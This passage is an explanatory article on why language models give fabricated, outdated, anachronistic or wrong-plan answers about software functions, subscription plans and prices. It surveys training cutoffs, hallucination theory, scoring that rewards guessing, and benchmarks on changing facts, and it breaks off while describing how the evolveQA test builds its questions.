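# Why language models get software versions, licensing tiers and changing product facts wrong

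## What counts as a versioned, tiered or changing product fact

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them every day what a function is called, where a setting is or how much a subscription costs. Cavero, Alonso and Ruiz-Cortés (2025), in *From Static to Intelligent*, define a *hallucination* as model output that looks plausible but is incorrect or made up. That definition covers both invented prices and prices that were right two years ago but are wrong today.

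Suppose an office manager asks whether the company's Microsoft 365 plan includes Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and what it costs. In July 2023 the answer was no, because Microsoft had just announced Copilot as an extra at $30 per user per month on top of the subscription. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026), a study of public price pages, reports that by September 2026 Microsoft was listing plans with Copilot built in at $18 to $32 per user per month.

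So the answer depends on the date and the plan. It also depends on the product, because GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a coding assistant that is also named Copilot and has its own price list. A company on an old desktop release may lack a button that its subscription includes. Sellers often set different prices by country or release a feature in some regions before others. The office manager's question only roughly identifies the product, and whoever answers it has to guess the version, exact plan, region and date. A *product fact* is a statement about what a product does, costs or includes, and it holds only for a given version, plan, region or date.

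### Four kinds of wrong answer

A *fabricated answer* was never true of any version or plan. For example, a model might tell a programmer to call `DataFrame.map_each_cell()`, but pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data, has never had a function of that name.

An *outdated answer* was once true but no longer is. For example, "Copilot is a $30 add-on" is outdated if given as the current price in September 2026.

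An *anachronistic answer* is true of an earlier or later version than the one the person asked about. For example, pandas 2.1.0 introduced the function `DataFrame.map`, so a model that recommends it for a project running pandas 2.0 is describing a later version than the one installed.

A *wrong-plan answer* assigns a feature, limit or price to a subscription plan that does not have it. *HORIZON* (García-Fernández, Parejo and Ruiz-Cortés, 2025) uses as its example a price list for Zoom, the video-meeting service, with a free plan called Basic and two paid plans, Pro and Business. Only the paid plans include cloud storage for recordings, so telling a Basic customer to save a recording to the cloud is a wrong-plan answer.

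The same answer can be outdated when a person wants the current fact and anachronistic when they have specified a version. An outdated answer is always too old, but an anachronistic one can also be too new for the specified version, and newer information won't correct it.

Sorting a wrong answer into one of these kinds requires a historical record, which is feasible for program code. In *LibEvoBench*, a test built at Delft University of Technology and the toolmaker JetBrains, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) covered 29 versions of three Python libraries and tabulated which public functions existed in each version. They can then look up any function that a model names. If it appears in no version, they label it "unknown", which is close to a fabricated answer. If it exists in the library's history but not in the requested version, they label it anachronistic. A third label, "invalid",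 covers a function that exists in the requested version but is wrong for the job, which is an ordinary mistake outside the four kinds above. The team notes that some functions accept arguments missing from their published signatures, so an "unknown" argument is occasionally valid.

Prices have no comparable inventory. Researchers who want last year's price usually go to the Wayback Machine, a public archive that saves copies of web pages at irregular intervals. If a model gives a price that no archived page shows, the model may have invented it, or the price may have been live only between two snapshots. This often makes it harder to tell fabricated answers from outdated ones for plans and prices than for code.

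### Training, cutoff and retrieval

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, its *weights*, until its predictions match the training text well. The weights then stay fixed until the developer updates the model. *Parametric knowledge* is the information a model can produce from its weights alone, without a supplied document or a search.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. From its weights alone, Claude Opus 3 could at best repeat the Copilot launch price, which Microsoft had announced one month before the cutoff. Its training data could not include the bundled plans of 2026.

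Even a new model's knowledge is out of date at release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, about five months after its cutoff, and the gap grows for as long as people use the model. One copy of its specification page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, lists the model's status as "latest". A later copy lists it as "legacy" and adds advice on moving to its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5 could not have learned of this change from its training, which had already ended.

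*Retrieval* is the usual way round a cutoff. When a question arrives, the system around the model searches the web or a collection of documents and puts what it finds in the *prompt*, the text the model reads before it answers. If the prompt includes the current price page, the model can copy the price from it.

Cipollone and colleagues argue that parametric knowledge still matters for code, even though many models can now search. A coding assistant may write hundreds of calls to library functions in a single file, and it looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. A model that has missed a change in a function detects no gap, so it writes the old call. Because the old call often still runs, nothing triggers a search. The argument is plausible, but the team tested models without tools and left complete coding assistants, which can search and run tests, for later work.

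A model can also decline to answer or respond that it lacks the current value, which researchers call *abstention*. This is the only sound response for some product facts. In September 2026, Gupta looked up the products of the 50 companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, leaving out the payments company Stripe because he works there. Of 52 products, 23 had no published price, and the sellers of about half of those directed visitors to a sales call or a demonstration. A model asked for the price of such a product should answer that the seller does not publish it.

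### Versions, deprecation and pinned projects

Software makers publish numbered *releases*. Many follow a convention called Semantic Versioning, which gives each release three numbers, as in 2.1.0. A maker raises the first (*major*) number for changes that are incompatible with earlier releases, the second (*minor*) for new functions that leave old ones working, and the third (*patch*) for repairs. These rules apply to a library's *API*, the named functions and parameters through which other programs use it. An incompatible change to the API is called a *breaking change* because code that worked before the upgrade stops running or runs differently after it.

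Developers usually mark a function as *deprecated* before removing it, meaning that it still works but is due to be replaced or removed. Under *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, they should publish at least one minor release with the deprecation before removing the function in a new major release, so that users have time to switch.

The pandas function mentioned above, which applies an operation to every cell of a table, went through this. The pandas manual for release 1.5 lists it as `applymap`, with no warning. The entry for pandas `DataFrame.map` dates the new name to release 2.1.0, and the manual's entry for `applymap` now carries a deprecation notice. note.nkmk.me's *pandas* tutorial shows that `applymap` still worked in release 2.1.2 but printed a `FutureWarning`. Spark, a system for processing data across many computers, offers a pandas-like interface with the same function names, and it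 adopted the new name in its own release 4.0.0, according to Apache Spark's *pyspark.pandas.DataFrame.map*.

| Library and release | `applymap` | `map` on a whole table |
|---|---|---|
| pandas 1.5 | the normal method | does not exist |
| pandas 2.0 | the normal method | does not exist |
| pandas 2.1 | works, with a warning | the recommended method |
| pandas on Spark, before 4.0 | the normal method | does not exist |
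| pandas on Spark, 4.0 | deprecated | the new name |

"How do I apply a function to every cell?" therefore has two possible answers, and the right one depends on two things the question leaves out. The newer name produces an error on pandas 2.0, while the older name still works on 2.1 but produces a warning that many people will scroll past.

Developers often can't upgrade to the newest release of a library soon, or at all. A large program may depend on hundreds of libraries, and moving one to a new release can break code that relies on another. Teams therefore *pin* their libraries by writing the exact release into a file, in Python usually `requirements.txt`, with a line such as `pandas==2.0.3`. Everyone who installs the program then gets that release, so an answer that is correct for the newest release can be wrong for a pinned project.

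Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 such files from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared the pinned releases with each library's full history. Many projects used releases well behind the latest one. For the three libraries in their test (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, all widely used in scientific computing), the pinned versions covered nearly the whole release history, and many were several years old. They kept only projects that at least ten users had starred, which should exclude some abandoned ones, but a count of files can't fully distinguish teams that chose to stay on an old release from projects that are no longer maintained. The files also come only from public code, and companies' private code may lag more or less.

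Version numbers are also an unreliable guide to what changed. Developers do not always follow the numbering convention, and a minor release sometimes breaks existing code, so LibEvoBench ignored version numbers and recorded changes function by function. Depending on the library, between 33 and 71 percent of the tracked functions appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters during the period. Official documentation can be incomplete too. PyTorch had included an object named `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but the official manual did not list it until version 2.4, in July 2024. Someone who checked a model's answer about `torch.Size` against an older manual would have wrongly concluded that the model had made it up.

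### Plans, features, usage limits and add-ons

Most software rented over the internet, known as *software as a service* (SaaS), has no version for the customer to choose. The seller updates it for everyone at once, but subscriptions vary between customers. The most systematic description of subscriptions comes from a research group at the University of Seville. *Pricing4SaaS* (García-Fernández, Parejo and Ruiz-Cortés, 2024) sets out the group's formal model, which the group has since applied to real price lists.

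In the group's terms, a *pricing* is the whole structure that a seller publishes. It contains *features*, which are characteristics that may lead a customer to choose one subscription over another, including things outside the program such as priority support. A *plan* is a subscription level, and the customer picks exactly one. An *add-on* is an optional extra, and the customer may buy any number of them. A *usage limit* caps how much of a feature the customer may use. A plan may exclude an add-on, and an add-on may require another add-on.

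The set of all subscriptions that a customer could validly buy is the pricing's *configuration space*. García-Fernández, Parejo and colleagues (2024), in *Racing the Market*, give its largest possible size. Each add-on is either in or out, so *m* add-ons allow 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2<sup>*m*</sup> selections, and each selection can go with any of the *n* plans:

maximum number of subscriptions = *n* × 2<sup>*m*</sup>

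One more plan adds another block of 2<sup>*m*</sup>. One more add-on doubles the total.

In the group's Zoom example, exclusions reduce the number of possible subscriptions. The excerpt has three plans: Basic (free), Pro ($15.99 per user per month) and Business ($21.99). It also has three add-ons: larger meetings for $50 a month, translated captions for $5 and phone dialing for $100. If every add-on were available with every plan, there would be 3 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 24 possible subscriptions. But Zoom sells phone dialing only to Pro and Business customers. Basic customers can therefore choose from 4 combinations of add-ons, while Pro and Business customers can each choose from 8. That makes 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 subscriptions, as García-Fernández and colleagues report.

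The answer to "Can I dial in by phone?" is therefore no on Basic, and yes for another $100 on Pro or Business. The answer to "How long can my meeting run?" is 40 minutes on Basic and 30 hours on the other two. The excerpt makes chat support conditional on an invoice above $50, so for some customers the plan name alone doesn't determine whether they get it.

*Pricing-Driven Resource Allocation in the Computing Continuum* (García-Fernández, Sedlak and colleagues, 2026) dates a second excerpt to March 2026. This excerpt has the same three plans at the same prices but a different set of add-ons: captions again, webinars for $79, and Zoom Sessions for $99, which a customer can buy only with webinars. A Pro customer therefore has six possible combinations, where three independent add-ons would give eight. Both are excerpts, so an add-on missing from one may still have been on sale.

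A usage limit often includes rules as well as a number, so an answer can get the number right and still mislead a customer about what they get. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) compares the caps on two AI services, Claude Code and ChatGPT, and finds that they differ in when the allowance resets, weekly for one and on a rolling basis for the other, and in what happens at the cap, where the service may stop or continue with a weaker model. Gupta found that unused credits carry over to the next period at the video maker HeyGen, while unused fast-processing time at the image maker Midjourney does not. Among 19 products that sell a subscription with a quota, 10 had price pages that did not specify how the quota was structured.

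### How fast subscriptions have grown and changed

In *Racing the Market*, the Seville group modeled 162 pricings from 30 services, using roughly one archived page per service per year from 2019 to 2024. The average number of features per service rose from 29.47 to 63.40, and the average number of add-ons from 0.68 to 3.16. The number of plans rose only 11 percent, staying around three or four. García-Fernández and colleagues suspect that sellers offer few plans to avoid overwhelming buyers, and offer variety through add-ons.

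Cavero and colleagues often cite GitHub, whose 2024 pricing had 3 plans, 81 features, 9 usage limits and 14 add-ons. With no restrictions, that would allow 3 × 2<sup>14</sup> = 49,152 possible subscriptions, but exclusions and requirements reduce the number to 8,960. They put the growth over six years at 81,354.55 percent, which implies a starting figure of 11. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, went from 10 possible subscriptions in November 2019 to 12,544 in 2024.

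These two are far from typical. Half of the 30 services had seven or fewer possible subscriptions in 2024, and eleven sold no add-ons. Salesforce and GitHub together account for almost nine tenths of the subscriptions in the 2024 data. The sample was also not random. The research group started with 13 services from its earlier work and added others from a published list of examples if the archive held at least four years of their price pages and most of those pages had a clear feature list. It left out services with vague or private pricing.

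The size of the configuration space is also an imperfect guide to how many facts a model can get wrong. In the 2024 data, Microsoft 365 had only 8 possible subscriptions, but its 4 plans and 60 features make 240 separate questions of the form "does this plan include that feature?" Any of the answers can change when Microsoft revises the page.

Sellers revise these pages often, and sometimes in confusing ways. Gupta lists dated changes from official announcements. Notion, a note-taking service, launched its AI functions as a paid add-on in February 2023 and later announced credit-based pricing for its AI agents, effective May 4, 2026. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, switched its self-serve plans from minutes to credits in August 2025, so an older answer would give the wrong unit as well as the wrong amount. Cursor, a code editor, repriced its Pro plan on June 16, 2025. The change confused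 customers, and Cursor published a clarification on June 30. Until then, even a careful reader of the official announcement could have misunderstood it.

Even people who study pricing pages closely can misread them. The Seville researchers modeled their 162 pricings by hand, and several authors cross-checked the work. García-Fernández and colleagues still name this manual step as the main source of bias in their data, because it may have missed or misclassified features. The group has also tried using a language model for this task, an experiment discussed with the other tests on plans and prices.

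## Why language models get such facts wrong

A language model that answers from its weights cannot check the source page, and it can get a price or function name wrong for several separate reasons. Mathematical proof supports one of these reasons, under narrow assumptions. Others rest on experiments, many of them with small or old models, and two common-sense explanations for why models mix up a product's plans are still conjecture.

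### Rare, arbitrary facts

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can get them right in sentences that never appeared in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess one that its training text never mentioned. Many product facts are more like birthdays. For example, nothing about video meetings in general implies that free ones end after 40 minutes.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The theorem extends one from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version of the 2025 paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

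The argument starts with a task easier than writing, which is to pick out the true statements from a mix of true ones and an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can do this, because it assigns each statement a probability, and those above some threshold can be counted as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate at sorting, provided that false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. No method can sort true birthdays from false ones for people whom the training text never mentioned, so a calibrated model will also generate false birthdays.

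How many facts did the training text miss? The proof borrows an estimate from the mathematician Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the *singleton rate*. With probability of at least 99 percent, their bound is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

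Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any of the questions, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of prices, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that price. Then *s* is 20 percent. If every price has 200 plausible wrong values, the second term is 1 percentage point and the third is about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must get at least 17.5 percent of such questions wrong. The usual summary, that a 20 percent singleton rate means at least 20 percent errors, leaves out these corrections. They shrink as the data grow, but with only a million statements they would lower the guaranteed minimum to about 7 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can keep errors to roughly the singleton rate,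 so for large datasets the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

According to this argument, most of a model's errors about prices involve prices that never appeared in its training text. The number of prices that appeared only once gives an estimate of how many are missing.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The training text must contain no false statements, and each question must have one correct answer that can be written only one way. Each answer must be random, with every option equally likely and independent of the answers to other questions. People must also ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Real training text contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to make things worse. But product facts aren't fully random. Prices cluster around familiar figures, and function names follow conventions, which sometimes helps a model guess correctly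 and sometimes leads it to produce a convincing fabrication like the `map_each_cell()` example above.

The bound is useless for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plan includes a feature. Each question has only one wrong answer, so the second term is 2, or 200 percentage points, which puts the guaranteed minimum error rate below zero. If yes and no were equally likely, a calibrated method could keep errors to about half the singleton rate, because half of its guesses would be right.

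The theorem also doesn't cover questions that leave out something the answer depends on. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones but means landlines. Similarly, the answer to "Does Zoom include cloud recording?" depends on the customer's plan, which the question doesn't name.

Kalai and colleagues report that other researchers' follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But the bound applies only to pretrained models, and developers train their models further before releasing them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. This leaves open why released models so often guess.

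### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model is 60 percent sure that a plan costs $20, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering still earns more on average at 5 percent confidence, and Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under this grading.

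Their remedy is to make mistakes cost something and to state the cost in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With confidence *p*, the average score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent gives 3 and 90 percent gives 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the 3 as 2.) At the 75 percent threshold, the model that is 60 percent sure of its $20 answer would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain.

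Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. Such scoring can rank a more error-prone model higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

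The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For GPT-5, this check cut correct answers from 49 to 42 percent of questions, and the published scores imply that it cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent. Most people who want to know a price would prefer the version with the check, but on accuracy alone all four models scored lower with it. When the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, all four scored higher with the check. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the check scored below zero, so declining every question would have earned more.

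This shows that the usual scoring discourages a useful fix, but the team didn't train any models under a different rule, so it doesn't show that the scoring caused the guessing. The causal claim is a plausible argument about how developers choose between models. Some developers now count errors separately. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, got more questions right than Claude Sonnet 5 in a test without web access, but also gave slightly more wrong answers. Counting only correct answers would have hidden the increase in errors.

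Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose search finds nothing conclusive still scores better by guessing. This matters for products whose sellers publish no price, because a search for the price can't succeed.

### Old and new text in the same training data

The theorem above assumes training text with one correct answer per question. Text about changing products breaks that assumption even if every page was accurate when it was written.

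Suppose a note-taking service raises the price of its Pro plan from $10 to $12, and the training data contain 900 pages with the old price and 100 with the new one. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, so an ideal model would complete the sentence "The Pro plan costs…" with 90 percent probability on $10 and 10 percent on $12. Its answer would be outdated nine times in ten if it picked words at random according to these probabilities, and every time if it always picked the most likely word.

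A model becomes more likely to give the new price than the old one only once more than 900 pages carry the new price. If 100 such pages appear every month and the old ones stay online, that takes over nine months. A model with a cutoff six months after the price change would have been trained on about 600 pages with the correct price and would still be more likely to give the wrong one.

A date in the question can help, because it changes which pages are relevant. Suppose 80 of the 100 new pages mention the year 2026, and so do 20 of the 900 old ones, perhaps because someone updated the date but not the price. The new price then appears on 80 percent of the pages that mention 2026, so the ideal predictor would give it a probability of 80 percent when the question mentions that year.

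The arithmetic follows from how pretraining works, but the example treats all pages alike and leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave this way.

### Effective cutoffs

Some evidence comes from models whose training data are public. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. This date can differ from the cutoff that the developer reports. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month it predicted best.

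RedPajama, an open model from 2023, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it fitted the mid-2019 version best. A search of the data showed that more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text came from versions before 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. A crawl from 2023 still picks up many old pages and old copies of pages. Developers run programs to remove duplicates, but the programs missed copies that differed only slightly, such as in spacing or citation numbers.

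Two versions of Pythia, another open model, allow a nearly controlled comparison. The standard version's training data included three copies of a March 2020 Wikipedia, and the model fitted that month's text clearly better than other months'. A second version, trained on the same data with duplicates removed, no longer showed this clear match and had an earlier effective cutoff. So the number of copies, as well as the newest date in the data, affected which version of Wikipedia the model fitted. Model size mattered little, as small and large models within each of the Pythia and LLaMA families fitted the same month best.

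These models are old, and current developers may handle duplicates better. The method also measures how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for the answers it gives. Some newer models show a clean cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates cutoffs from questions about past events, found that Grok 4's performance stayed high until late 2024, then dropped as its refusals rose.

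Developers sometimes acknowledge the problem by publishing two dates. Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, as February 2025. For Claude Fable 5.1 itself, both dates are June 2026. A single date per model may still hide a lot of variation, since *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, notes that what models know also varies by company and type of fact. A model's effective cutoff could easily be earlier for a small software company with few pages about it than for Microsoft, though none of these studies measured cutoffs for software products.

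### When the model holds both facts

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that gives an old answer has failed to learn the new one, or has learned both and still gives the old one. It used 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, among heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. The four models tested were small and had public weights (two sizes of Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). All were *base models*, which have had pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

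For each change, the team compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the old and new names under a plain question ("Who is the CEO of…?") and a dated one ("As of [date], who was…?"), with a date from the new holder's term. They kept only the cases in which the model gave the new name a reasonably high probability under the dated question, which was 28 to 66 percent of the cases, depending on the model. In 4.1 to 10.3 percent of the retained cases, the old name was more probable under the plain question and the new name was more probable under the dated one. They call this *parametric temporal conflict*.

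Putting a short date at the start of the plain question restored the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts, while an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact restored it in only 15 to 42 percent. The success rate for dates is high partly because the team had selected cases in which a differently worded date already produced the newer name.

The team also copied the models' internal state at one layer from the dated run into the plain run, which switched the preferred name in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts. This is good evidence that the newer fact was in the weights and that the date affected whether the models preferred it.

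Most of the outdated preferences fell outside the study's definition of conflict. Across all 8,746 changes, the old name scored higher than the new one about 53 to 54 percent of the time under the plain question. Llama had the most conflicts, 596, but these were only about one in eight of the cases in which it preferred the old name. In the others, the new name either scored too low to count as learned or scored below the old name even with a date. Missing or weak knowledge may explain many of these cases. Hossain and colleagues also warn that their percentages don't estimate how often users get outdated answers. They compared probabilities for two given names because the base models often failed to write a usable name when left to answer freely.

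The study also did not test page counts, as in the 900-to-100 example. The team hypothesizes that models give old facts because the training text repeated them more. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked three Llama and Mistral models about facts in particular years, such as a basketball player's team in 2014. Their results complicate the hypothesis, because without documents to consult, the models tended to do better on facts that had changed more often. Özer and Yıldız suspect that frequently updated pages are also more common in training data. If so, frequent change is less of a problem when people write a lot about the subject, at least when the question names the year.

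Released models show a similar preference for old facts. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) found that at least 20 of 67 models knew about the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of answers to plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100 percent. The position of the date mattered too. In a smaller follow-up with step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of answers when the current date was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. With reasoning on, an "as of" phrase in the question itself eliminated such answers for seven of eight models.

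The format of a question may also affect whether a model gives the current answer. Phan and Nguyen note that in evolveQA, a test based partly on updates to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to answer in their own words.

It would be useful to know when a model has a newer answer than the one it gives. Hossain and colleagues' automatic method for detecting conflicts did little better than chance, though *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results on the broader task of spotting outdated facts.

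### Changes after the cutoff

A model's training data can't include a change made after its cutoff unless someone announced the change before then. Vietnam's parliament, for example, adopted the provincial reform on June 12, 2025, so training data that ended later that month could include the new provincial map before it took effect.

Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so by December 2026 their built-in knowledge was about six months old. If sellers revise a given price once a year on average, at random times, the chance of at least one revision is 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39 percent, after six months and about 86 percent after two years. The once-a-year rate is made up for illustration, and actual rates surely differ between a list price and a usage limit on a new AI feature.

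Models may be worse at abstaining on questions about product facts than on questions about recent news. The date in a question about an event in November 2026 is a clue that the model's data don't cover it, but "How much does the Pro plan cost?" includes no such clue, and the model may have learned a price that was correct last year. Grok 4's rising refusals in *LLMLagBench* therefore don't show that it would also decline to give an outdated price.

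### Two conjectures about plans

Neither rarity nor age fully explains why a model would attribute a Pro-only feature to the Basic plan. Two other explanations seem plausible, but no published experiment appears to isolate either one.

Language models may learn facts about products with similar names and then mix them up. Many sellers call their plans Pro, Business or Enterprise, and Microsoft and GitHub both sell something called Copilot. The closest support for this explanation is a discussion of book and article references by Kalai and colleagues. People usually mention a published work in several places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

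"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates this kind of failure with an old type of language model that predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of…", because the word that decides it came earlier. If both cases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that didn't distinguish "Pro" from "Business" internally would have the same problem with any feature that differs between the plans. The comparison is loose, because modern models process the whole question. A proper test would hold the facts constant and vary only how similar the plan names are.

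Documentation may also contain too little about what a plan lacks. Sellers advertise features, so a page about Zoom Pro is likely to mention cloud recording, but they have little reason to state that Basic doesn't include it. A comparison table may show the exclusion only as an empty cell or a dash, which can disappear when a program converts the page to plain text for training. The model would then learn a strong connection between Zoom and cloud recording but little about the exception. However, many price pages do mark exclusions clearly, and customers complain about missing features in public forums. Settling the question would require counting such statements in real training data.

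### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Expected wrong answer | Where it should be most common | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, arbitrary facts | fabricated | obscure products and details that few pages state | a document with the fact, or abstention |
| Grading that rewards guessing | any kind, in place of "I don't know" | models that developers selected on accuracy alone | penalties for wrong answers |
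| Old text outnumbering new | outdated or anachronistic | recent changes to long-established products | a date or version in the question |
| Change after the cutoff | outdated | models long past their cutoff | newer information only |
| Similar plan names (conjecture) | wrong-plan | sellers with near-identical names | a clear description of each plan |
| Unstated exclusions (conjecture) | wrong-plan | features that a cheaper plan lacks | documents that list exclusions |

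Several causes can produce the same outdated price, so counting errors doesn't identify the cause. Adding a date to the question helps narrow it down. If the answer improves, the newer price was probably in the model's weights. If it doesn't, the price may have changed after the training cutoff, or the model may never have learned the new one well.

For code, whether an answer is too old or too new helps identify the cause of the error. A change after the training cutoff can only make an answer too old. An imbalance in the training text should pull answers toward whichever release people wrote about most, so a programmer using an early release should sometimes get functions introduced in later releases. LibEvoBench's version-by-version record can be used to check this.

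The two conjectures about plans also predict different errors. If models confuse similar names, they should wrongly tell Pro customers that they lack a feature about as often as they wrongly tell Basic customers that they have one. If the errors arise because documents rarely list what a plan excludes, most should be of the second kind.

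## Question-answering tests on facts that change

Researchers measure how often a model gives outdated answers by asking it about facts that have changed and comparing its answers with a dated record. Most of these tests use news, Wikipedia or government documents. One, evolveQA, draws mainly on announcements about software services, so it is the closest match to questions about product facts.

### Early tests

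*StreamingQA* (2022) arranged questions along a 14-year archive of news articles, so that researchers could test how a model adapted to new information at different points in it. Models answered better after further training on newer text, and when they could retrieve newer articles. But the archive was fixed and soon went out of date. *RealTime QA* (2022) instead published new questions about current events every week. It took about 30 questions a week from news quizzes such as CNN's, according to *OKBench* (2025), a later test built from news. FreshQA kept about 600 questions, and people revised the answers as the facts changed. Some of its questions contain a false premise, which a good answer should correct.

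A wrong answer on such a test could mean that the model never saw the new fact, or that it saw it and gave the old one anyway. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) began to separate these cases in *EvoWiki* by comparing copies of Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts, from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. They call a fact "stable" if it stayed the same throughout, "evolved" if it was established and later changed, and "uncharted" if it first appeared after January 2024, which they took as the models' cutoff.

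Tang and colleagues then asked two small models to answer from memory. On questions about a single fact, Llama 3.1 8B got 31.6 percent of stable facts, 7.0 percent of evolved facts and 10.8 percent of uncharted facts right. Mistral 7B did slightly worse on all three. When they also accepted outdated answers, Llama's score on evolved facts rose to 24.6 percent, so it gave an old answer about two and a half times as often as the current one.

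Much of this was unavoidable because most of the evolved facts changed after the cutoff, so the models could not have learned the new versions. The models also scored suspiciously high on uncharted facts, which were supposed to be new. Lucky guesses may explain part of that score. Another likely reason, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge, is that people often add old facts to Wikidata late. A fairer test of recall would use facts that changed before the cutoff.

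### How evolveQA turns announcements into questions

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, built such a test at Purdue University and AWS AI Labs. AWS is Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage. The team collected AWS's "What's New" posts from 2019 to 2024, Microsoft's updates about its competing service Azure, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then did most of the sorting and writing, for about $400:

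1. Claude read each document and listed its main topics and the product or disease that each one concerned. One AWS post was about Snowball Edge, a device for moving large amounts of data, and Claude described the topic as high-capacity storage for data migration.
2. A clustering program grouped similar topics. Claude named the groups, merged duplicates and removed topics that didn't fit, repeating the process up to five times.
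3. For each pairing of a product with a topic, the team cut the documents into pieces of three sentences and clustered those too. Each cluster covered one *attribute*, a specific detail that might change. One attribute of Snowball Edge was its support for data transfer through NFS, a common way of sharing files over a network.
4. Claude read pieces with different dates from the same cluster and wrote a question about the attribute. For Snowball Edge, the question was how much data the device can store for NFS transfers.
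5. Claude checked which documents contained an answer, extracted it from each one, and combined the results into a reference answer.

The reference answer depends on the model being tested, because the test excludes every document published after that model's cutoff. It also excludes any question that had only one answer before the cutoff.

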